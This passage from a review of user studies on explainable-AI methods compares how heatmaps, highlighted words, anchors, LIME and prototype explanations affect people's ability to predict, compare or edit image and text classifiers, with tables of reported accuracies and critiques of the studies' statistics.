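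Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, where most labels are correct. The group shown similar photographs, which was second from last on the dogs in the table, came first with 82.9%. The other groups scored below the 81.1% achieved by accepting every label above a fixed confidence. People who saw explanations of the classifier tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when two-thirds are wrong. Reporting the answers for correct and incorrect outputs separately, as HIVE did, helps distinguish this tendency from skill at finding errors, which a single accuracy figure can't do.

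By the same estimate, people on ImageNet who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who saw heatmaps did 2 to 4 points better. People who saw the map made without the classifier also did 2 to 4 points better, so the gain can't have come from learning what the classifier relied on.

### Choosing between two models

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help people compare models' behaviour across many images, as a developer must when deciding which model to release. The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning, so they were not laypeople.

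The participants compared two networks for detecting trains and buses. One was trained on correctly labelled photographs, and the other on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks had the train-or-bus label, so it actually detected cars. After studying 32 examples with both models' outputs, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs and answered three questions about which to deploy. In a separate counterfactual simulation task, they saw a photograph and the correctly trained model's output, and predicted whether the output would change if a large patch were blurred.

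One group saw no heatmaps. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either during training only or during the test as well. Im and colleagues used rules to draw the oracle maps, which were meant to point people towards the answer. In the model comparison, the map highlighted a vehicle or a rectangular area if the model detected a train or bus, and some other object if it didn't. If the two models agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map.

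Without heatmaps, people scored 67.8% on choosing the better model and 56.9% on counterfactual simulation. The other groups scored as follows:

| Heatmap | Better model: training only | Better model: also in test | Blurring: training only | Blurring: also in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

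None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after correcting for six comparisons. But each group had only five to seven people. Even if every answer counted as independent, a heatmap would have had to raise accuracy by more than 20 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The gains of 8 and 11 points when the oracle maps stayed in view could be real or due to chance.

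The study does show that people didn't fully decode the oracle maps. In the model comparison, the difference between the two maps always indicated the better model, yet people who saw both maps still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Even when the rule behind a heatmap is simple, people may not discover it from 32 examples.

Explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, as Im and colleagues say, but only with oracle maps on one task. When asked how the two models differed, 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned false alarms on cars, compared with 1 of the 6 without maps and 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. On the blurring task, the maps apparently made descriptions worse. The main pattern was that blurring never changed an output of "no train or bus". Five of the 6 people without maps noticed this, but only 4 of the 12 with oracle maps and 3 of the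 24 with real heatmaps did. One person with Grad-CAM heatmaps instead thought the model did poorly on vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees.

The last comparison involved few people, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand tries. The result also fits what participants said about their methods. Many of those who saw heatmaps only in training looked for similar examples, while those who had them throughout mostly tried to interpret each heatmap. People who focus on the details of individual heatmaps can easily miss a pattern that is obvious from the model's outputs.

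### Fair and biased face recognition

Laypeople did no better at recognising a biased model in *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025). Forty people compared heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, from pairs of face-recognition models. The fair model was trained on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and the two biased models were trained on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front.

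When the alternative was the model with only frontal views of dark-skinned faces, people favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.36). When it was the model with only frontal views of light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). These p-values assume that every answer is independent, although each participant gave many, so the second result is less certain than its p-value suggests. Participants' confidence did not indicate which model was fair. The heatmaps therefore failed to reveal the bias and may have made the biased model look better.

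In the husky experiment, by contrast, heatmaps worked because the bias involved a specific part of the image, the snow behind the animal. A model trained without dark-skinned faces in profile has no such region. It performs worse on one group of photographs than on another, but it may still rely on the eyes and nose, as a fair model does. *FaceX* (2024) similarly argues that heatmaps of single images are a poor basis for general statements about how a face classifier behaves. Comparing the model's error rates for the two groups in each pose would be a more direct way to find this kind of bias.

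### What 68 studies show together

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications, enough to check whether heatmaps help more on some tasks than on others. Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations from the papers she found. The studies had to use heatmaps from real attribution methods on real neural networks that classified images or did something similar, such as answering questions about them. They also had to measure how well people performed a task, not only how much they liked or trusted an explanation. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople.

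She did not filter the studies by quality. Only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, so even requiring one would have excluded almost half.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with a baseline without explanations:

| Outcome reported at least once | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps helped | 55.3% |
| Heatmaps made no difference | 70.2% |
| Heatmaps did harm | 29.8% |

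The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. The husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, for example, counts as both a benefit and a null result, since Grad-CAM helped people but plain gradients didn't.

Müller divides the tasks into those about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, and those about the image, such as naming a bird or diagnosing a fracture. Her study-by-study appendix shows a benefit in 21 of 32 studies with tasks about the AI and in 5 of 15 with tasks about the image.

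Like Colin and colleagues, she thinks that heatmaps help when people need to know where the evidence is, which they more often do in tasks about the AI. She found the most consistent benefits in detecting biases. In one study of tasks about the image, heatmaps didn't help people estimate a person's age from a photograph, presumably because they already knew where to look for wrinkles but struggled to turn wrinkles into a number of years. Heatmaps did help in two studies that used them to teach people to tell similar species or other categories apart, where learners didn't yet know which details to look at.

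In tasks about the AI, heatmaps helped mostly when the model was wrong. People tend to assume that what is easy for them is easy for a model, and a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of a simple photograph can correct that assumption. In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the model was right, because a heatmap for a wrong label directs people to misleading evidence. In one study of doctors diagnosing eye disease, heatmaps improved accuracy when the disease was present and lowered it when the eye was healthy.

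How much heatmaps help people spot a bias or bug depends largely on whether the fault affects where the model looks. Two of the reviewed studies asked people whether they would recommend a model for sale. Heatmaps made people less willing to recommend models that relied on irrelevant features, but not unwilling enough to reject them outright. In the later study, heatmaps did not help with models that had learned from wrong labels. People mostly ignored the heatmaps for these models and judged by the outputs. Im and colleagues' car detector had this second kind of fault.

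The division into two kinds of task is not always clear. Müller counts Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, in which people accepted or rejected a classifier's label, as tasks about the image, but she counts HIVE's first task, in which people accepted or rejected a model's output, as one about the AI. In her appendix, she also marks the two HIVE studies of that task as showing a benefit, although they compared people's performance only with guessing. Moving these studies to the image group would narrow the gap between the shares of studies with a benefit, from 66% for AI tasks and 33% for image tasks to 63% and 41%. Müller describes the line between the categories as thin and warns against reading too much into her percentages.

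Counting results this way can show that heatmaps don't help people in general and that harm is common enough to take seriously. It can't measure the average benefit, because it treats a gain of 2 points the same as one of 20, and a study of 10 people the same as one of 700. It also favours studies that make many comparisons. If heatmaps had no effect, a study that tested six methods independently at the usual 5% level would still have about a 14% chance of finding at least one false benefit. Null results are just as hard to interpret, because many of the studies were too small to detect a modest gain.

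The review also cannot prove that the task causes the difference, because studies of bias detection and medical diagnosis differ in their images, models, participants and comparison groups as well. A direct test would keep the photographs, model and heatmaps the same and randomly assign people either to predict the model's output or to classify the photographs themselves.

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by pooling effect sizes instead of counting outcomes. Haag (2025) did this for classification tasks in which people had help from an AI that gave explanations. People performed better with this help, but the explanations were not the main reason. The estimated effect also depended on the studies' risk of bias, so Müller's decision to include studies of any quality may have affected her counts too. Haag's analysis covers many kinds of explanation and measures task performance,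 so it doesn't show how much heatmaps in particular improve people's predictions of a model.

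## Experiments with highlighted and extracted words in view

In many experiments on text, people can see the highlighted words while they guess the model's output. Some researchers show the whole text with highlighting, and others show only the extracted words. Both formats risk leakage, meaning that the words shown may give away the output.

### Five ways to choose the highlighted words

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In one part, 445 crowdworkers guessed whether a neural network had labelled film reviews positive or negative. The network was right on 83% of new reviews. In the other part, 406 crowdworkers guessed whether a network had assigned newsgroup posts to Christianity or atheism. That network was right on 94% of new posts.

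Workers saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted. The words were chosen using gradients, LIME with 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the text, or word omission, which deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's probability falls. In the comparison condition, the highlighted words were chosen at random.

The instructions warned that the model could be wrong, and Nguyen included far more errors than the networks normally made. The model was still right in 62% of the film-review trials and 69% of the newsgroup trials, so a person who always named the true label would have scored the same. The table below combines the results for 10 and 20 words.

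| Highlighted words | Films: all | Films: model right | Films: model wrong | Newsgroups: all | Newsgroups: model right | Newsgroups: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 56.9% | 44.5% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 52.0% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 82.3% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 68.4% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 90.7% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
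| Gradients | 85.1% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 76.8% |

Nguyen considers the model's errors the most revealing cases, because people who go by the text itself predict the wrong output. With the better methods, workers correctly predicted about 80% of the errors on film reviews. They must have inferred those outputs from the highlighting.

The gap between real and random highlighting probably overstates the benefit, though. When the network had classified a film review correctly, workers with random highlighting matched it only 57% of the time, even though they could read the whole review. Apparently many of them relied on the highlighted words, and random words misled them. A group with unhighlighted texts would have shown whether this was so, but Nguyen didn't include one. The best method gained 35 points on films and 17 on newsgroups over random highlighting, compared with 25 and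 10 over always naming the true label.

In a further test on the film reviews, Nguyen replaced some of the ten words chosen by gradients with random ones. Accuracy fell from 86% with no replacements to 80%, 76%, 74% and 65% with two, four, six and eight. Ten random words gave 53%, so even two genuine words helped somewhat. Workers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.4 with random highlighting, where accuracy was barely above chance, and 3.7 with the best methods.

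Nguyen also scored the highlighting with a version of the deletion test. The correlation between this score and workers' accuracy ranged from −0.16 to 0.37, depending on the task and on whether the model was right.

Some explanations failed because the model had learned odd associations between words and classes. The network treated the names "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive review, and both were highlighted in a review that it wrongly labelled positive. Most workers guessed "negative". In another case, an email plainly from the atheism newsgroup had "seminary", "thank" and "question" highlighted, all of which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. Workers guessed "atheism", but the model had classified it as "Christianity". Nguyen suggests also showing the words that count against the output, or how often each highlighted word occurs in each class.

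### Seeing only the selected words

When people see only the extracted words, they can't answer by reading the rest of the text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained one network to pick ten words from a film review and a second to reproduce a classifier's output from those words. Because they trained the two networks together, the first learned to pick the words that best predicted the output.

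Workers on Mechanical Turk then judged the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone, and their answers matched the classifier's output 84.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 83.3% for people who had read the full reviews, which average 231 words in this collection. With a different classifier and one selected sentence per review, people matched the output 77.4% of the time.

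These scores are hard to interpret. Workers saw words from more than one explanation method, mixed together, but the paper reports their accuracy only for its own method. It also gives no score for random words, so any ten opinionated words might have done as well. When workers found the words neutral, the researchers counted the review as neither positive nor negative in computing accuracy. If that means they dropped such reviews, and a tenth of the reviews were neutral, the true match rate would be 76%. Workers also judged the reviewer's opinion rather than the classifier's output, though the two usually matched because the classifier was right on 90% of reviews.

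Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, built a general framework around this kind of test. They treat an explanation as a message. A classifier C produces an output for a text x, an explainer E picks some words from the text, and a listener L, whom they call the layperson, tries to recover the output from those words. The measure is

communication success rate = the share of texts for which L(E(x, C(x))) = C(x)

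The listener can be a person or a simple program. The human version used four annotators, two per task, and each task had 200 texts. The paper's acknowledgements thank seven people for discussions and for taking part, so the annotators were probably fellow researchers rather than laypeople.

One task used film reviews. In the other, the classifier labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators saw the whole second sentence and a few words from the first. The extracted words appeared as a shuffled cloud, which can lose the meaning they had in context. For example, one lukewarm review said that a film had "nothing brilliant" and was "not a highly recommended movie". The explainer's five words included "brilliant", "recommended" and "good", and the program acting as listener predicted "positive", although the classifier had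 labelled the review "negative".

The table shows results for four explainers of the same classifier. The attention explainer picks the words with the most weight in the classifier's attention layer, and the erasure explainer picks words by repeatedly removing the one with the most attention.

| Explainer | Films: matched classifier | Films: gave true label | Sentence pairs: matched classifier | Sentence pairs: gave true label |
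|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 73.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% | 76.8% |
| Erasure | 89.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Attention | 89.3% | 88.3% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| Trained together with a listener | 96.8% | 89.3% | 58.0% | 70.0% |

For every explainer in the table, people found the true answer on the sentence pairs more often than they matched the classifier. That makes sense, because the annotators were told to predict the label of the text. They were doing the classifier's task from fewer words, and they matched its output mostly when it was right.

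The last row comes from an explainer trained together with a program that acted as its listener. Treviso and Martins worried that the pair could settle on a code, such as "film" for positive and "movie" for negative, and score perfectly with words that explain nothing. To prevent this, they banned very common words such as "the" and gave the explainer the classifier's output only some of the time. In a trial where the explainer always had the output by the end of training, the listener recovered 99.9% of the classifier's outputs on film reviews, but the explainer used a much narrower range of words.

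The precautions seem to have worked on film reviews, since people recovered 96.8% of the outputs from fewer than three words per review. A typical message was "great excellent". On the sentence pairs, the program recovered 93.5% of the outputs from this explainer's words, while people recovered 58% and said they were unsure about 65% of the items. The program had evidently learned to use a signal in the words that people couldn't see.

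### When the rationale is all the classifier reads

In these tests, people usually had less text to work from than the classifier. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gave both the same text by using a method called FRESH. One model reads the whole text and scores its words. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring part, and a separate classifier trains and runs on that extract alone.

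In the human test, Mechanical Turk workers did the classifier's task, using extracts from 100 film reviews and 100 passages. Each passage came with a question and a proposed answer, and workers had to say whether the answer was true or false. Three workers judged each extract, and the majority judgment was used. The extracts contained about 30% of each review and 20% of each passage, either as one continuous block or as scattered words. Some extracts came from FRESH, some from the earlier method of Lei and colleagues, and some were random.

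| Source of the extract | Films: continuous | Films: scattered | Passages: continuous | Passages: scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 88% | 84% | 57% | 66% |
| FRESH | 92% | 87% | 69% | 65% |

Workers shown extracts that human annotators had marked scored 99% on film reviews and 87% on passages. Those shown a random stretch of a film review scored 84%, which is perhaps the most useful result here because it suggests that almost any third of a review conveys much of the reviewer's verdict. Scores with FRESH's extracts were 8 points higher, but with 100 reviews the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points.

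All these percentages measure agreement with the true label, not with the classifier's output. The classifier scored about 94% on films, so the difference there is small, but it scored only about 67% on the passages. A worker who matched all its outputs on the passages would also have scored about 67%, so the 69% for FRESH doesn't show whether people would predict those outputs well.

Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the extracts were plausible, which they call a secondary aim. They don't present the experiment as a test of prediction. They acknowledge that their method doesn't show why the extractor picked a given passage or how the classifier uses it. Even when people and the classifier read the same words, they may reach the same answer for different reasons.

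### Highlighted words against similar texts

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, compared highlighting with examples, as others had done with photographs. Their model classifies a text by its similarity to learned prototypes, each linked to a training text. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw either the five closest prototypes or words highlighted by an attribution method. One task used sentences from film reviews, and the other was to judge whether a sentence answered a question. Three workers judged each item.

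| Explanation | Film sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Five closest prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that prototypes help people reproduce the model's decisions more than the other methods. But the lead over LIME is only 2 or 3 points, and with 50 examples per task, the margin of error would be about 7 points on the film sentences.

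The two groups also answered different questions. On the sample form for prototypes, participants see five matched reviews with their labels, all "positive", and have to say what the model decided, which they can do just by counting the labels. On the form for the attribution methods, positive words are coloured green and negative words red, and participants have to give the sentiment of the review rather than the model's decision.

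Xie and colleagues used the most accurate versions of the model, which were right on 97% of the film sentences and 95% of the questions. A careful reader could therefore have outscored every group in the table by ignoring the explanations and predicting the correct answer each time. The random prototypes are a weak comparison for the same reason. People who saw them scored below 50% on the film sentences, presumably because the labels on unrelated reviews misled them. The researchers also tested people without explanations, which is a more useful baseline, but the benefit they claim in the text is over random prototypes.

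### Recent work on highlighted text

Many researchers who develop rationale methods ask people only for ratings. In *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024), for example, human judges scored rationales from 100 film reviews for usefulness, completeness and fluency. The new method averaged 3.90 for usefulness, compared with 3.82 for the better of the two other methods.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, returned to forward simulation with a classifier that groups words into concepts and highlights the words in each. They report from their experiments that this kind of highlighting lowers people's trust when it marks irrelevant or misleading words.

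Their training method addresses the problem of private codes, such as highlighting "film" to mean positive. One language model describes in ordinary English what the highlighted passages for a concept have in common, and another uses the description to highlight new passages. The classifier is penalized when its highlighting differs from the second model's. A private code would be harder to sustain because an English description has to convey what the highlights mean.

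Highlighting is also used in the written answers of large language models, where people are usually asked to check the answer. In *HoT* (2025), people judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. They took about 47 seconds per answer when the supporting facts were highlighted, nearly 25% less time than without highlighting. Because they could see the answers, the study tested verification rather than prediction.

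### What a correct guess shows

Suppose a model labels a review negative and the extracted rationale is "dull, lifeless". A person who sees only those two words recognizes both as criticisms, assumes they were picked because they support the output, and answers "negative". The person can answer correctly without knowing anything about how the model treats other reviews.

Two variants of the four-word review model both give "lifeless" a weight of −1 and "funny" +1.5, but the first gives "dull" −2.5 and the second −0.5. Both label the original review negative, and "dull, lifeless" is a fair rationale for either. On the review "Dull but funny", the first model scores −1.0 and the second +1.0, so they disagree. Someone who correctly recovered the output on the original review still could not tell which model produced it.

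When the whole text is visible, people may not even need the rationale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises the same concern about language models used in place of people, which can predict the output without using the explanation. Including many of the model's errors, as Nguyen did, largely solves this problem, because in those cases the text alone would suggest the wrong prediction. It doesn't solve the first problem, since a person who predicts an error from the highlighted words has still only read off the output those words support.

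Treviso and Martins defend the test by arguing that explanations exist to communicate. They criticize most other evaluations, including counterfactual simulation, for sidestepping this practical goal. If a person can't get from the stated evidence to the output, the evidence hasn't explained that output to them. On this view, it isn't a flaw that the words reveal the answer.

This is a good defence of a limited claim. Explanations can fail the test, and it distinguishes between methods. People recovered 89% of the model's film outputs from the five words chosen by attention, but only 74% from the five chosen by gradients. The experiment is less convincing as a test of whether people can anticipate a model, which is how *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* classifies Nguyen's experiment. In ordinary use, a method like LIME explains an output the model has already produced, so people don't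 need the explanation to guess it.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because an accurate explanation can lead people to the wrong answer. "Clint" was an accurate clue to what the network was doing, but it misled people because the network, strangely, took the name for praise. A method that highlighted a word of actual praise instead would have scored better and hidden the fault. Researchers who choose methods by this score alone may therefore favour explanations that make a model look more sensible than it is. A person who had worked out how the network treated "clint" could use that to predict its response to the next review that mentioned the name, but none of these experiments tested whether anyone did.

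## Experiments on text and tables that test what people have learned

If people see explanations only during training, they have to learn the rules behind a model's outputs before the test, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes. In experiments on text, explanations have seldom helped people do this.

### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. One neural network labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81% of the time. Another used personal records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. Ten students took a second test with the other kind of data and a different explanation. After exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 responses remained. About half the responses came from forward simulation (predicting outputs for new inputs) and half from counterfactual simulation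 (predicting outputs for edited inputs).

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. Some students saw LIME's weights for words or columns. Others saw anchors, which are if-then rules that nearly guarantee an output. For a sentence, an anchor is close to an extractive rationale because it is a few words that are enough for the output. "Decision boundary" explanations changed the input step by step until the label flipped. "Prototype" explanations showed the known case most similar to the input, as found by a separate network that classifies inputs by that similarity. The composite explanation showed all four side by side.

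The table gives the change in accuracy after people saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (−8.6 to +10.6) | +11.25 (+2.4 to +20.1) |
| Anchors | +1.71 (−7.7 to +11.1) | +5.01 (−3.6 to +13.6) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (−6.0 to +13.4) | +1.68 (−8.4 to +11.8) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (−15.2 to +11.3) | +5.27 (−4.8 to +15.4) |
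| Composite | +3.80 (−7.3 to +14.9) | +0.33 (−10.0 to +10.6) |

Before they saw any explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for records. Only LIME on the records produced a significant gain (p = .014). LIME's effect on reviews could be anything from a 9-point loss to an 11-point gain.

Even the gain on records is less certain than its p-value suggests. If none of the explanations had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of .014 or lower about 13% of the time. The composite explanation included LIME's weights, yet it added only a third of a point on the same records. The extra material may have distracted people from the useful part, or LIME's gain may have been partly luck, but the margins of error are too wide to tell.

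Hase and Bansal also grouped the results by type of test instead of type of data. In this grouping, the only significant gain came from prototypes in counterfactual simulation, at 9.53 points (p = .032). In forward simulation, prototypes scored 2.64 points below the baseline. The researchers suggest that prototypes may help only when they appear beside the input they explain, as they did in the counterfactual test.

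Students rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both reviews (4.78) and records (5.36), although it had barely improved students' predictions on reviews. The ratings also failed to predict whether individual answers were correct. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A weak link is still possible, as the researchers acknowledge, but asking people whether an explanation is good would be a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

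### A "bittersweet" film

An explanation can look reasonable and still not help people predict a model's output, as one item from the counterfactual test shows. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, people got 7 of 13 predictions right, and none of the explanations raised accuracy above the first round's.

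The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Under this rule, the model would almost always classify sentences containing the word as positive. The edit had removed the word, so the rule no longer applied, and even a careful reader who noticed this would have had to guess the model's prediction.

LIME's explanation wrongly suggested that the label would stay "positive" after the edit. It started from a baseline of 0.91 in favour of "positive" and gave each of five words a weight smaller than 0.04. The edit replaced three of those words, and by LIME's arithmetic, deleting all three would leave the score above 0.8. LIME also had no weights for "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", because they weren't in the original sentence.

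The decision-boundary explanation showed a version of the review that the network labelled negative, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes. People couldn't tell whether "teary" and "devoid" would have the same effect. The prototype was a favourable review of another film, with no words marked as important.

Hase and Bansal contrast this failure with a success. The network labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and the label stayed positive after an edit that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the two words LIME gave most of the credit. With LIME or the prototype, 5 of 6 answers were correct, up from 3 of 6. But the output stayed the same here, whereas it changed in the "bittersweet" case, so explanations that simply made people expect no change would produce both results. Such explanations would not raise the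 overall score, because half of the edits in the test changed the output.

The edits were also strange. A program replaced up to five words with others that had similar positions in a map of word meanings, and Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write the resulting sentences. A network may behave erratically on such sentences, and then even a very good explanation of its output on the original would be little help.

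Forward simulation used real reviews, so strange edits can't explain its weak results. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) repeats the four steps of that test, with 20 reviews to study and 10 to predict. Three groups saw different explanations of the same reviews, and their accuracy was almost the same afterwards as before.

### Anchors and the right to say "I don't know"

In an earlier study, Ribeiro and colleagues got much better results with anchors, partly because they measured something different. Their 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its outputs for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. The researchers told them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

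For each task in the table below, the first two columns come from the study. The third is an estimate of the score people would have had if they had guessed on every case they skipped and been right half the time.

| Explanations seen | Income: right when answering | Income: cases answered | Income: score with guessing | Rearrest: right when answering | Rearrest: cases answered | Rearrest: score with guessing |
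|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 54% | 83.1% | 63.5% | 71% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 66% | 98.1% | 55.4% | 77% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 72% | 97.8% | 24.6% | 62% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 81% | 72.9% | 63.1% | 64% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 73% | 95.8% | 45.4% | 71% |

With anchors, people were usually right when they answered, and they recognised many of the cases that the rule didn't cover. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task after one anchor, compared with 28.5 after one LIME explanation. The gap in precision was wider for a model that answered questions about two photographs. People were right 93% and 99% of the time with an anchor, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME.

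The results differ when the estimates include guessing. Anchors beat LIME in two of the four comparisons, one on income and one on rearrest, and people predicted rearrest no better with two anchors than with none. Hase and Bansal criticise the study for letting people skip cases. When they required their own participants to answer every case, anchors added 5 points on the income records, with a margin of almost 9 points either way.

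Which measure is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. Someone checking a model that advises on bail might well prefer to recognise when they can't predict its output. For most purposes, though, how much of the model's behaviour a person can predict matters more. After seeing a single anchor, people made no prediction on more than half of the income cases and three-quarters of the rearrest cases. Each student saw anchors on one of the two tables and LIME on the other, so each percentage comes from about 13 people and is rough. The small groups may explain why precision with LIME on the rearrest task fell from 98% to 73% after a second explanation.

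Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were not.

### Changing the model's mind about a hotel

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a much better chance to learn. Their 173 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so they couldn't predict the model well just by working out the right answer. One model was a linear classifier with 87.8% accuracy, which adds up word weights like the four-word review model but has a far larger vocabulary. The other was BERT, a large neural network pretrained on text, with 89.8% accuracy.

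For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence and, if possible, change its label, without altering what the review said about the stay. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but couldn't make up a complaint about rude staff. They saw the model's confidence update as they typed. In the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw highlighting that updated with each edit. The 10 test reviews had no highlighting, and one came after every two training reviews so that people had less to remember.

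Two of the groups working with BERT saw explanations from a simpler model trained to imitate it. Arora and colleagues collected another 13,700 hotel reviews, recorded BERT's outputs, and trained a linear model to reproduce them, which it did for 88.2% of the reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to the linear model's weights. The other saw the same highlighting and a list of "global cues", the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 most towards "fake".

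| Model | Explanation in training | Outputs guessed correctly | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Imitation's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
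| BERT | Imitation's weights and global cues | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, which were barely better than a coin toss. This negative result is stronger than the earlier ones for two reasons. First, participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw how the model responded to about 225 different texts. Second, people could not predict even the linear model, which many researchers consider inherently interpretable, after seeing its exact weights. The 95% interval for the effect of showing those weights is −2.1 to +6.7 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. The accuracy figures also combine training and test, because people always guessed before they saw the highlighting. They therefore include guesses from the first few reviews, when nobody had learned much.

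The effect of removing the highlighting was clearer when people edited text to flip a model's labels. In training, people who could see the linear model's weights flipped 36.7% of its labels, more than four times as many as the group without them. In the test, without highlighting, the two groups did equally well. Integrated gradients also helped people flip BERT's labels in training but not in the test. LIME didn't help at either stage.

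Training with the linear model's weights may have had some lasting effect on how far people could lower the model's confidence, but the evidence is inconsistent. Arora and colleagues write in their text that people who had trained with the weights lowered the confidence by 3.0 points more in the test than the group without them, a difference they call significant at the 5% level. Their table of estimated effects gives 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +6.0, and marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

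The global cues had by far the largest lasting effect. People who had trained with them flipped 31.6% of BERT's labels in the test, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. They also lowered its confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2. The imitation's highlighting alone gave a smaller benefit in the test, and this benefit was again significant only at the 10% level.

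People followed LIME's highlighting, so inattention doesn't explain why LIME failed. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% if people had chosen words at random. This was the highest share for any explanation. But changing the words that LIME marked lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those marked by integrated gradients or the imitation.

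The group with global cues was the best at changing BERT's output but no better than the others at predicting it. Speith and colleagues had expected intervening to take more knowledge than predicting, but here limited knowledge helped more with editing. Arora and colleagues point out that people may learn a few associations without learning how everything in a text combines. In the four-word review model, someone who knows only that "dull" counts heavily against a film can flip "Great but slow" from +1.0 to −1.5 by adding the word, but wouldn't know how the model would label "Funny but slow". The live confidence score also stayed on during the test, so people could try a word and take it back.

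### A price formula in plain sight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, removed another obstacle by showing laypeople the whole model while they predicted it. The model estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

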